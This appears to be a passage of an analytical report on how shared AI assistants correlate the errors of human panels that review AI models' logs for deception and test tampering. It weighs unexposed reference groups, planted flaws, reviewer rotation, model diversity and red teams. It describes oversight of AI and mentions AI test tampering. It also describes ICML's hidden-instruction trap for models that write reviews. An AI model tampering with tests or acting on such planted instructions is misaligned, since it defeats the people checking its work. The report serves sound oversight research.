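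Carro and colleagues tested group discussion in their October 2026 study of debates between AI systems. Participants privately chose between two claims and stated their confidence, then answered again after reading a debate. Some then discussed the question for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator, before giving a final answer.

In these groups, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after people read the debate, but the increase was not statistically significant. Accuracy was 62.2% after the discussion, so talking did not raise it further. Reading a debate significantly improved the accuracy of people who judged alone, from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI system arguing for one answer did not significantly improve their accuracy, which suggests that reviewers may benefit more from seeing the case for both verdicts than from seeing one recommendation.

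Discussion helped much more in Navajas's experiment, where groups of five at a live event answered general-knowledge questions together. This may be because those groups could pool different facts and ways of estimating, while Carro's participants had all just read the same debate. If so, nine reviewers will gain more from discussion when they have read different logs than when they have read the same AI summary.

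Pressure to agree can reduce accuracy, at least among AI systems. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three copies of one model to reach a consensus, the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The earlier finding that correct minorities tend to give way also comes from panels of AI models, so it may not apply to people.

People were more accurate when they were more confident. After reading a debate, they were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. This may help explain why weighting votes by confidence worked well in the same study. Reviewers should record their confidence along with their first verdict, because agreement with an assistant may later make them more confident without making them more accurate.

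### Influences that come before the first verdict

Even when people lock in a verdict on a log before seeing the AI's advice, the verdict can still depend on which logs an AI system chose to show them, as with the records that Claude models helped select for Anthropic's researchers. A laboratory would therefore also need people to judge some randomly chosen logs. With thousands of logs, they could read only a sample, which might not include a rare problem.

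Recording a verdict before seeing the AI's answer also does not remove the influence of having used the assistant on earlier cases. If all nine reviewers have picked up the same habit from it, their locked verdicts could agree for that reason, and comparing these with their verdicts after seeing the AI's answer would not reveal it.

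## What can a group that has not used the AI reveal?

An unexposed reference group is a set of evaluators whom a laboratory keeps from using an AI system so that it can compare their judgments with those of users. If the users have all learned the same mistaken habit from the system, this comparison might reveal it, while comparing the users with one another won't.

The most useful cases are those where the laboratory knows the AI is wrong. The laboratory can then count how often each group gives the same wrong answer as the AI. Suppose the AI mistakes tampering with a test for routine debugging, and users make the same mistake in 45% of their verdicts on such logs, compared with 30% for non-users. The non-users' mistakes must have another cause, such as confusing logs or shared training, and users would probably have made about as many for the same reason. The AI's influence therefore accounts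 for about 15 of the 45 percentage points.

This gap matters more for a panel than for one person. If reviewers' errors on these logs are otherwise independent, a majority of a nine-person panel will make the same mistake as the AI on 38% of the logs if the panel is made up of users, compared with 10% if it is made up of non-users.

Comparing only total error rates could hide the effect. For example, reviewers might sort logs into tampering, honest mistakes and routine debugging, with the AI wrongly labeling the tampering logs as routine debugging. Users and non-users might both misclassify half of the tampering logs, but the users' errors would be much more alike if they labeled 45% of those logs as routine debugging and 5% as honest mistakes, while non-users labeled 30% as routine debugging and 20% as honest mistakes.

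The laboratory also needs to compare the groups on cases the AI gets right. If the AI is wrong in 15% of cases, and a user's error rate on those cases is 15 points higher as a result, the user's overall error rate rises by only about 2.3 points. A three-point reduction in errors on the other 85% of cases would more than offset this, at least for an individual.

### How large the groups need to be

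To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 30%, using the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.15² ≈ 160

independent judgments. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Only cases the AI gets wrong count towards the 160. If the AI errs on 15% of cases, each group has to judge about 1,070.

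The number of judgments needed rises when the same people judge many cases, because someone who falls for the AI's mistake once is more likely to do so again. The formula for the effective number of judges also applies to one person's judgments. If any two of those judgments have a correlation of 0.1, a group of 40 people would need to judge six of the AI's mistakes each, for 240 judgments in all, and a group of 20 would need to judge 36 each, for 720 in all. Nine people could never provide enough, because even an unlimited number of their judgments would be worth only 90 independent ones.

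Judgments of the same log also tend to be alike. If both groups judge the same logs, differences in difficulty affect them equally, which makes the comparison fairer. But if the logs contain only a few distinct mistakes by the AI, recruiting more people will show how tempting those mistakes are and reveal little about other mistakes.

### Planting flaws

A laboratory rarely knows the truth about a model's alignment, but it can create cases with known answers. Staff could take logs they understand well, insert a flaw such as a rewritten test, and run the assistant on the altered logs to see which flaws it misdescribes. They would also need unaltered logs, because otherwise a reviewer who called everything suspicious would get a perfect score.

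Planting flaws reduces the number of cases needed, but if there are too many, users might notice the assistant's mistakes and trust it less than they normally do. Each group would need 160 independent judgments if the assistant were wrong about every log, and 400 if it were wrong about 40% of them. Users would have more reason to keep relying on it at the lower error rate.

The flaws should be neither obvious nor nearly impossible to find. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper. If AI users and non-users both miss almost every flaw, comparing them can't show whether the AI made reviewers worse at finding flaws. A small trial would let the laboratory discard such flaws before the main test.

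People can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. A group that has not used the AI may also share its mistakes, especially if both learned the same theory of how models behave. Finding no difference between this group and the AI's users therefore doesn't show that the users are right.

A difference between the two groups can still be useful on ordinary logs, where the answer is unknown. If users call 8% of logs concerning and non-users call 14% of the same logs concerning, staff should re-examine the logs that the groups judged differently, without assuming that the non-users were right.

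### Degrees of non-exposure

"Has not used the AI" can mean several things, and each kind of reference group can reveal a different influence.

| Reference group | What its members avoid | What may still influence them |
|---|---|---|
| Has never used AI systems | Advice, and habits learned from direct use | Papers and colleagues whose ideas came partly from AI |
| Has not used them for months | Advice and recent habits | Older habits |
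| Has not used them on this task | Advice on these cases | All habits from earlier use |
| Has not used the model under test | That model's advice and habits specific to it | Related models with the same defects |

To measure the effect of AI advice on a case, the laboratory can compare users with people who go without AI for that task only. Measuring AI's effect on long-term habits requires people who have avoided it for longer, and they are harder to find and to compare fairly with users.

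People who choose to avoid AI differ from users in other ways. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asked its 2026 reviewers whether they wanted to work under a ban on language models. Kim and colleagues report that 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred a policy allowing limited use, and half would accept either. In a later survey, about a fifth of the reviewers who gave reasons for not using a language model mentioned distrust of its abilities. If a laboratory built its reference group from people who chose to avoid AI, they might call more models unsafe because they distrusted AI in general. The laboratory could then mistake the effect of that distrust for an effect of not using the assistant.

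Random assignment avoids this problem. The laboratory would recruit people willing to work with or without AI and randomly choose who works without it. On average, the two groups would start with the same skills and opinions.

### Crowd workers who used AI anyway

A reference group is useful only if its members work without AI. Researchers who pay people online for human judgments have struggled to ensure this for years. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, used language models when asked to summarise research abstracts. That task suited language models particularly well, so the estimate is weak evidence of how often workers use them for other tasks.

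Suspected AI use can vary greatly between the websites used to recruit participants. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in mid-2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as copying questions and pasting in answers. They suspected 84% of participants on Mechanical Turk but only 8% on Prolific, a site used mainly by researchers. When they asked 50 other Prolific participants not to use AI, they suspected none, although the drop from 8% could have been chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

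Researchers may also fail to notice AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers online, and 44 had seen AI use in their data. Among the researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that some of the less experienced had missed it.

The most direct and more encouraging evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 research submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions. 5% of the workers produced 64% of the affected submissions, so excluding them would remove most of the problem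 if researchers could identify them. The true rate could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services, whose records the study didn't include.

Punishment probably didn't keep the rate low. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 assisted submissions where the instructions had prohibited AI and a payment decision had been made. The workers were paid for all 60. About half of all assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for written text doesn't check. Such a detector wouldn't check a safety reviewer's verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" either.

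### Developers who won't work without AI

Professionals who depend on AI every day may be harder to recruit than crowd workers for a group that works without it. In August 2025, METR began a larger version of its randomised trial of AI's effect on software developers' speed. It collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks, but METR (2026) concluded that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do half their work without AI.

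Of the developers who did take part, 30–50% said in METR's surveys that they hadn't submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed to the refusals.

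The raw results suggested that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR believes the true reduction was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing. A reference group could have a similar gap if the reviewers who rely most on an assistant refuse to work without it. The experiment would then leave out the people who may be most likely to repeat the assistant's mistakes.

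METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks they wanted AI for. Assigning each developer to use AI on everything or nothing would also reduce this problem, but would make recruitment harder and the results less precise. A safety laboratory could easily adopt fixed tasks because it already chooses which logs its reviewers read, but it would still have to persuade reviewers to read them without AI help.

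### A conference that banned AI for some reviewers

Several academic conferences have tried to keep AI out of peer review. The computer-vision conferences CVPR and ECCV banned reviewers from using language models in 2026. ICML did the same in 2025 but adopted two policies for 2026. One prohibited language models entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge papers or draft reviews.

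The organisers explained the change in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025). About 40% of the past reviewers they surveyed said that losing AI help with writing would hamper them and that they might stop reviewing. To find enough reviewers for the stricter policy, ICML required authors who wanted their papers reviewed without AI to be willing to review without it too.

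ICML also tried to catch people who broke the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid instructions in each paper's file telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by coincidence. The method identified 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. The conference rejected 497 papers because their authors had nominated one of these reviewers.

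Those 795 reviews were only about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban. The trick mainly catches people who give a model the whole file and paste its answer into their review. In the anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, even though the survey excluded people who had already been caught. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified about half of a sample of reviews written under the ban as wholly or partly AI-generated. The true rate is uncertain because Pangram can make mistakes and some reviewers may not admit using a model.

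ICML's rules also made a randomised experiment possible. Among reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers allowed it, the organisers assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to limited use. On 940 papers reviewed by people from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). Reviewers' confidence was also nearly identical between the groups.

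This is strong evidence that the ban barely changed average scores, but weaker evidence about AI use, because many people in both groups used AI. Pangram classified 48% of the banned group's reviews as human-written, compared with 35% of the other group's. If the ban changed whether AI was used in only those 13 percentage points of reviews, the results are compatible with AI changing the scores of those reviews by up to about half a point. The survey suggests a much larger gap in use, since 91.5% of reviewers under the limited-use policy reported using a language model. If that is closer to the truth, the effect could be at most about a tenth of a point.

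The experiment also can't show whether AI made reviewers' mistakes more alike. Average scores could stay the same even if a model made everyone too generous to some papers and too harsh on others. Nobody knew which scores were correct. If the researchers had planted flaws in some papers, they could have compared how often the two groups missed them.

### The cost of secret AI use

When members of a reference group secretly use AI, their judgments become more like those of users, and the measured effect shrinks. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which an estimated 13% of the group without AI used it anyway. The table applies this rate and the two higher ones from ICML to the earlier example, in which the AI's influence raises the error rate from 30% to 45%. It assumes that secret users repeat the AI's mistakes as often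 as open users do.

| Share of the reference group secretly using AI | Difference the laboratory would measure | Independent judgments needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 points | 160 |
| 13% | 13.1 points | 210 |
| 22.5% | 11.6 points | 270 |
| 52% | 7.2 points | 730 |

A laboratory can supervise a few dozen reviewers much more closely than ICML could supervise thousands. For example, *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) describes an experiment that required screen recordings to check whether participants had used unauthorised help. Reviewers could also work on computers without access to AI, which would be easier to arrange for a two-hour session than for a month.

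ICLR, another machine-learning conference, requires reviewers to write an initial report without AI. It treats substantial mismatches between that report and the final review as misrepresentation. This may deter reviewers from changing their minds for good reasons.

### Non-users may be worse judges

People who avoid AI may know too little about it to judge it well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine people to decide whether a person or an AI system had written each of a set of articles. Five of the nine often used language models for writing, and the other four rarely or never did.

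On the first 60 articles, half of them AI-generated, the frequent users correctly identified 93% of the AI-generated articles and mislabeled 4% of the human-written ones as AI-generated. The other evaluators identified 57% and mislabeled 52%, so they did little better than chance. Yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users. Across 300 articles, the majority vote of the five frequent users misclassified only one.

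The judges' explanations suggest why experience helped. The inexperienced judges treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, whereas the frequent users recognised the particular words and sentence patterns that models overuse. Safety reviewers may need the kind of knowledge that Anthropic's researchers gained from using Mythos 5.1 every day.

The study doesn't prove that using AI caused the difference. Russell and colleagues first found one frequent user who was exceptionally good at the task and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. These people might have been unusually careful readers anyway. Nine participants are also too few to represent users and non-users in general.

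Experience with one company's models seemed to carry over to another's. Four of the five frequent users had never used Claude, but three of them caught at least 96.7% of the articles it wrote. The fourth caught 80% and wrongly labeled 30% of the human articles as AI-written, having relied heavily on words typical of ChatGPT. Reviewers who avoid only the model under test may therefore keep much of their skill, although they may also keep habits learned from similar models.

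### A measuring instrument or a decision-maker

Lack of experience would be especially harmful if the laboratory let non-users make the final decision. In the earlier example of a shared adviser, a panel of nine was right 90.1% of the time without AI and 86.0% with it. The panel without AI would lose this advantage if inexperience reduced each member's accuracy from 70% to 67%. At 60%, its majority would be right only 73% of the time.

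To help measure the AI's influence, a reference group should have skills similar to the users', but it doesn't have to be more accurate. Suppose people who have never used AI miss tampering 45% of the time because they don't know what to look for, while experienced users miss it 45% of the time because they follow the AI's advice. Because both groups have the same miss rate, the laboratory might wrongly conclude that the AI had no effect.

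The safest way to measure the effect of advice is therefore to have experienced reviewers work without the assistant on randomly chosen cases. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, is testing this approach in 2026. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work alone, with a language model they can use freely, or with one that comes with more structured guidance. A safety laboratory could do the same with logs, some with planted flaws, and investigate whenever unaided reviewers raise a concern that those using the assistant miss. Nobody would have to give up AI permanently, and each reviewer would work both with and without it, so the comparison wouldn't be between people with different skills. But it wouldn't reveal habits that reviewers had already learned from AI.

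## Does rotating people or models restore independence?

Writing down a verdict before opening the assistant doesn't remove habits learned from it, so a laboratory might instead change who judges or which assistant they use. It could take some of its nine reviewers off AI for a few weeks at a time, which helps only if the assistant's influence fades once people stop using it. It could also bring new people onto the panel, which helps only if they don't arrive with the same habits, or give different reviewers different models, which helps only if the models make different mistakes.

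### Keeping an AI system's mistakes

People can keep making an AI system's mistakes after they lose access to it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people whether images of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones, supposedly to diagnose an invented disease. Some participants also saw labels from a fictitious AI system. The labels were right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the other ten, which all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

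In one experiment with 199 participants, people who used the AI misclassified 35% of those ten images, compared with 6% for people without it. Everyone then judged 25 more images unaided. On images of the same kind, the former users were wrong 18% of the time and the others 5%. The gap fell from 29 points to 13, so a little under half of the AI's influence remained. The former users also tended to follow the AI's bias on new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. More than half of the people who used the AI had noticed that it made mistakes.

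Another experiment, with 197 people, varied whether participants worked with the AI first or alone first. Those who started with the AI misclassified 37% of the critical images while they had it and 33% afterwards, which was not a significant improvement. Those who started alone misclassified 7%, but this rose to 37% once they had the AI. A period without AI may therefore do little to protect reviewers when they go back to using it.

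The same researchers found a similar pattern in a newer study of 175 students, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of the critical images with the AI and 19% after losing it. Those who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% and 7%, although the difference between the groups after losing the AI was not statistically significant. In a later experiment, a general warning about errors and bias reduced carry-over, but in a third, warned users still made more errors than people who never had the AI.

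Real medical training may have the same effect. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) describes a study in which trainees repeated an AI system's bias in later unaided decisions, but did slightly better on the kinds of case the system had got right. In the lung-scan experiments, too, AI assistance during training made people more accurate but gave their committees a larger dependence penalty.

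### Drift in verdicts given before the AI's

An AI system can also influence verdicts that people give before they see its answer. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad. Fifty people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on those answers, and it classified 65% of the sets as more sad.

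New participants then judged each set, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Before working with the classifier, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, their first answers averaged 56.3% "more sad", reaching 61.4% in the last block of trials. There was no such increase when other people's answers replaced the classifier's. Reviewers who lock their verdicts could drift in the same way, and their errors would become more alike because they would all drift in one direction.

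The classifier had exaggerated people's bias because their answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", it reproduced that tilt. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. If a laboratory trains an automated judge on its reviewers' verdicts and then lets the reviewers consult it, the judge could feed an exaggerated version of their bias back to them. The risk would be greatest for fuzzy judgments, on which reviewers are least consistent.

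### How long the influence lasts

None of these experiments shows how quickly the influence fades. Vicente and Matute tested people in the same session, and Glickman and Sharot's participants were still using the AI. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to test the same people several times after they stopped using the AI.

Some effects of using AI last for weeks after people stop. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, randomly assigned 61 students to do creative tasks with or without GPT-4 for five days. The AI improved the students' ideas only while they had it. But when everyone listed uses for a sponge without AI about a month later, the former users' ideas were still more alike, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33 for the other students (1 means identical in meaning). The two groups had been almost equal before the experiment. *Human Creativity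 in the Age of LLMs* (2024) also reports that ideas stayed more uniform after people stopped using a language model. Neither result shows that people keep making the same mistakes.

Changes in belief can last longer. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which an AI system corrected people's misconceptions about psychology in a personalised conversation. Two months later, these people still held fewer misconceptions than those who had a neutral conversation with an AI. The influence was helpful here, but the experiment suggests that a few weeks away from an assistant wouldn't necessarily undo what a reviewer had learned from it.

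If the assistant's influence fades only partly after reviewers stop using it, that may not be enough to restore a panel's accuracy. Suppose that, in the shared-adviser example, these reviewers still judge as the assistant would have 30% of the time, half as often as before. On the logs the assistant gets wrong, each reviewer would be right 49% of the time and a majority of nine 48% of the time. A panel that had never used the assistant would be right about 90% of the time on those logs, and one still using it about 8%.

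### Losing skill

Reviewers who stop using AI may also be out of practice. This would make them less accurate, but wouldn't necessarily make their errors more alike, because each reviewer could miss different things.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths in the bowel on the screen. After its introduction, the system was on or off depending on the date, which is close to a rotation in which reviewers use an assistant only on some days. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterwards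 (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

But the study had no comparison group, and much else changed. Poland suspended a screening programme, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the second. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before AI was introduced. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that something besides reliance on AI may have lowered detection. The data are also from 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and concern an image detector.

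A newer Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of patients before they used an AI detector, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after it was removed. For experienced doctors, the colonoscopies after removal took place an average of about four months after those with AI. The researchers suggest that the Polish effect might be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

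The two studies conflict less clearly than their main results suggest. The Norwegian results are compatible with a fall of up to about 5 points among experienced doctors, not much less than the 6-point fall in Poland. Neither study recorded whether different doctors missed the same growths, so neither can show how AI affected the correlation between doctors' errors.

Experiments with general-purpose assistants also disagree. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people did arithmetic or reading comprehension in randomised experiments. Those who lost access to AI after 10–15 minutes then did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* found no such harm in an exercise immediately after the AI-assisted task, and some of the gains carried over.

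There is little evidence about longer use of such assistants. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that people's unaided accuracy on new claims fell steadily over four weeks of conversations with an AI. But as *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) points out, the study had no comparison group, so the same decline might have occurred without AI.

### Bringing in newcomers

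A laboratory could also replace its evaluators. James March's 1991 paper *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* explains why replacing experienced members with less knowledgeable ones can help an organisation. March simulated an organisation whose members try to learn about a world with 30 features, each either +1 or −1. For a safety panel, one feature might be whether rewriting a failing test is a sign of deception.

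The simulation works as follows:

1. Each of 50 members starts with a random belief about every feature: +1, −1 or no opinion. The organisation has its own set of accepted beliefs, which starts empty.
2. In each round, members who disagree with an accepted belief adopt it with a fixed probability.
3. The organisation learns from members who are right about more features than its accepted beliefs are. Where most of them disagree with an accepted belief, it may switch to theirs.
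4. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs. Learning then stops, even if some of those beliefs are wrong.

If members adopt the accepted beliefs quickly, they agree before the organisation has learned what the best-informed of them knew. March then replaced some members in each round with newcomers who had random beliefs. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but the accepted beliefs already included most of what those people knew. Moderate turnover therefore improved the organisation's knowledge when members learned quickly. It also helped the organisation keep up when the world changed, which a group in complete agreement couldn't do.

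A shared assistant could have much the same effect as March's accepted beliefs, especially if the laboratory updates it with reviewers' notes and everyone quickly adopts its answers. But March's organisation always learns from members who are better informed. A laboratory often can't tell which reviewers are right about a model's hidden goals, so it might train newcomers out of correct opinions. Newcomers who have used the same assistant for years elsewhere would also bring less variety than March's random recruits.

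Intermittent contact is an easier way to delay agreement. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of points. Depending on the group, members could see each other's solutions always, only in certain rounds, or never. Groups in constant contact had better average solutions than people working alone but found the best possible route less often. Groups in intermittent contact found it about as often as people working alone, and their average solution was nearly as good as that of groups in constant contact.

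People who could save and reload their own best solutions explored less, which had effects similar to constant contact. A reviewer who works away from colleagues but keeps reopening last month's AI-written notes may also benefit less from the separation. In the route problem, people could easily recognise a better solution by comparing the lengths of two routes. Reviewers who meet after working apart have no such measure for deciding whose interpretation of a log is better.

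### What happens when auditors change

Financial auditing offers evidence from real inspections. US law requires the partner in charge of a public company's audit to change after five years, and EU rules generally require listed companies to change their audit firm after ten. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied Chinese companies that had to change audit partners and found that auditors required corrections to the accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first.

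The extra corrections in the departing partner's last year came before the successor took over, so a new partner's perspective can't explain them. The departing partner probably looked harder because the successor would soon examine the same accounts. A laboratory might get some of this benefit without replacing anyone, by telling reviewers that someone else will rejudge a sample of their logs.

New auditors also know less about the client. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) found that the quality of companies' financial reports was lower in an audit firm's first two or three years than in years four to eight, and Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent reporting was more likely in the first three years. These results may be partly due to companies in trouble having more reason to change auditors. Changing only the partner preserves more knowledge than changing the whole firm, so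 a laboratory would probably do better to replace one or two reviewers at a time than all nine.

Auditor rotation is mainly meant to stop auditors from becoming too close to their clients. It does much less to correct errors in methods that all auditors learned in the same training. Similarly, replacing a reviewer may reduce loyalty to colleagues but leave shared mistakes in place if the new reviewer uses the same AI assistant and the same theory of deception as the last one.

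### Giving reviewers different models

Assigning models from different companies is easy, but adds little independence. The errors of the three models in Spiro's forecasting study had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the three are worth

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

independent models. Nine models with the same correlation would be worth only about 1.3. Spiro's figure is probably too high, but three models are worth only 1.4 even at 0.56, the correlation among leading models that compared responses. Different models may not suggest very different things to look for, either. *IDEAFix* (2026), which tested ways of prompting models to be more creative, found that models from different companies tended to produce similar ideas.

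If a laboratory uses several models, it should probably let each reviewer stick with one. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model of writers who repeatedly work with an AI assistant. The writers may converge on one style or keep separate ones, depending on whether they share the assistant and whether it learns from their writing. If judgments behave similarly, having every reviewer use every model in turn would spread each model's tendencies across the whole panel.

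Using different models can also show how much reviewers rely on them. Suppose the laboratory assigns models to reviewers at random, and model A classifies a log as safe while model B classifies it as unsafe. In the shared-adviser example, reviewers adopt their model's answer 60% of the time, so the share who call the log safe will be 60 percentage points higher among A's users than among B's. This difference is the same whether or not the log is safe, so the laboratory doesn't need to know the right answer. A difference this large would show up in a few dozen verdicts.

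The comparison works only when the models disagree. If two models are each 85% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.77, they disagree on about 6% of logs. Model B makes about 80% of model A's mistakes, and on those logs both groups of reviewers are misled in the same way. The laboratory could learn how much its reviewers rely on AI and still miss most of the AI's mistakes.

The same comparison could help measure how long AI influence lasts. After taking the models away, the laboratory could give everyone new logs on which A and B disagree and check whether former users of A still leaned towards A's answers. It could repeat this after one, two and four months to estimate how long reviewers need to spend away from AI.

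### Comparing gains and costs

The table extends the shared-adviser example, with the accuracy of each assistant and the rate of adoption unchanged. When three models are in use, three reviewers use each one. All three models give the same answer in a share of cases equal to their error correlation, and they err independently in the rest.

| Arrangement for nine reviewers | Majority right |
|---|---|
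| All use the same assistant | 86.0% |
| Three experienced reviewers stop using AI, but half of its influence on them remains | 87.0% |
| Three experienced reviewers stop using AI, and none of its influence remains | 88.5% |
| Three newcomers, each 60% accurate, replace three users and work without AI | 86.8% |
| Three models with an error correlation of 0.77 | 87.8% |
| Three models with an error correlation of 0.56 | 89.5% |
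| Nobody has ever used AI | 90.1% |

None of these changes makes the panel as accurate as one that has never used AI. Using three models would do so only if the correlation between their errors were below about 0.48. The assistant's accuracy matters too. A single shared assistant that was right 90% of the time would raise the panel's accuracy to 90.6%, which is higher than the panel reaches with three less accurate models whose errors have a correlation of 0.56.

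The newcomers illustrate March's argument. They are 60% accurate, while the people they replace are 79% accurate when using the assistant, yet the panel improves slightly because the newcomers' errors don't depend on the assistant. If they were less than about 55% accurate, they would make the panel worse. The laboratory also has to recruit and train them, give them access to confidential material, and wait while they learn the job. It would then have to keep replacing people, because the newcomers would lose their advantage once they relied on the assistant as much as everyone else.

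Taking experienced reviewers off AI requires less recruitment but more time, since they can read fewer logs without it. Many may object, as METR's developers did. It also gives them practice in working unaided. The main uncertainty is how long they would have to go without AI.

Using different models takes little money or staff time, but a laboratory may not want to send records of an unreleased model to a competitor. It could run an open-weight model on its own computers instead, though it would lose some accuracy if that model is weaker. Even a short trial on logs that aren't confidential would show how closely the laboratory's reviewers follow their assistants.

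## Does a separate red team catch shared errors?

A laboratory could keep the same panel and ask a red team, a second group whose task is to find flaws, to check the panel's conclusion. The red team will miss any mistake it shares with the panel.

In the shared-adviser example, the panel of nine reaches the wrong verdict in about 140 of every 1,000 cases. Suppose a red team of three people, each 70% accurate alone, judges the same cases, and the laboratory re-examines every case in which most of the red team disagrees with the panel. If the red team uses an assistant, that assistant is also 85% accurate, and the members adopt its answer 60% of the time.

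| What the red team uses | Red team's majority right | Wrong verdicts it disputes, out of 140 | Correct verdicts it disputes, out of 860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's assistant | 84.5% | 28 | 43 |
| Another model, with an error correlation of 0.56 | 84.5% | 68 | 83 |
| No assistant | 78.4% | 110 | 186 |

The red team without an assistant is the least accurate, but it catches about four times as many of the panel's mistakes as the one that shares the panel's assistant. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a red team. But the unaided team creates more work, because staff have to re-examine 296 cases instead of 71.

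These figures apply only if the assistant is the sole link between the red team's mistakes and the panel's. Real red teams usually have more in common with the people they check than a shared assistant.

### What can be separated

A red team can be separate from the panel in several ways, which remove different shared errors.

| What is separate | Shared error this can remove | Shared error that can remain |
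|---|---|---|
| People | Slips by particular reviewers, and pressure to agree with colleagues | Mistakes learned in the same training |
| Information | Errors in the summary, sample or dataset that the panel used | The same misreading of different evidence |
| AI tools | Mistakes made by the panel's assistant | Mistakes common to many models, and habits from earlier use |
| Methods | Blind spots of a particular test or way of reading logs | A wrong idea of what counts as safe |
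| Reporting line | Reluctance to contradict a manager who wants to release the model | Honest mistakes |
| Pay | Reluctance to lose income by objecting | Honest mistakes |

Separate pay and reporting lines matter most when everyone on the panel has the same incentive to approve the model.

### Twenty-seven programs written apart

The best-known test of whether people who work apart make separate mistakes comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without communicating, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them produce. The method's predicted reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

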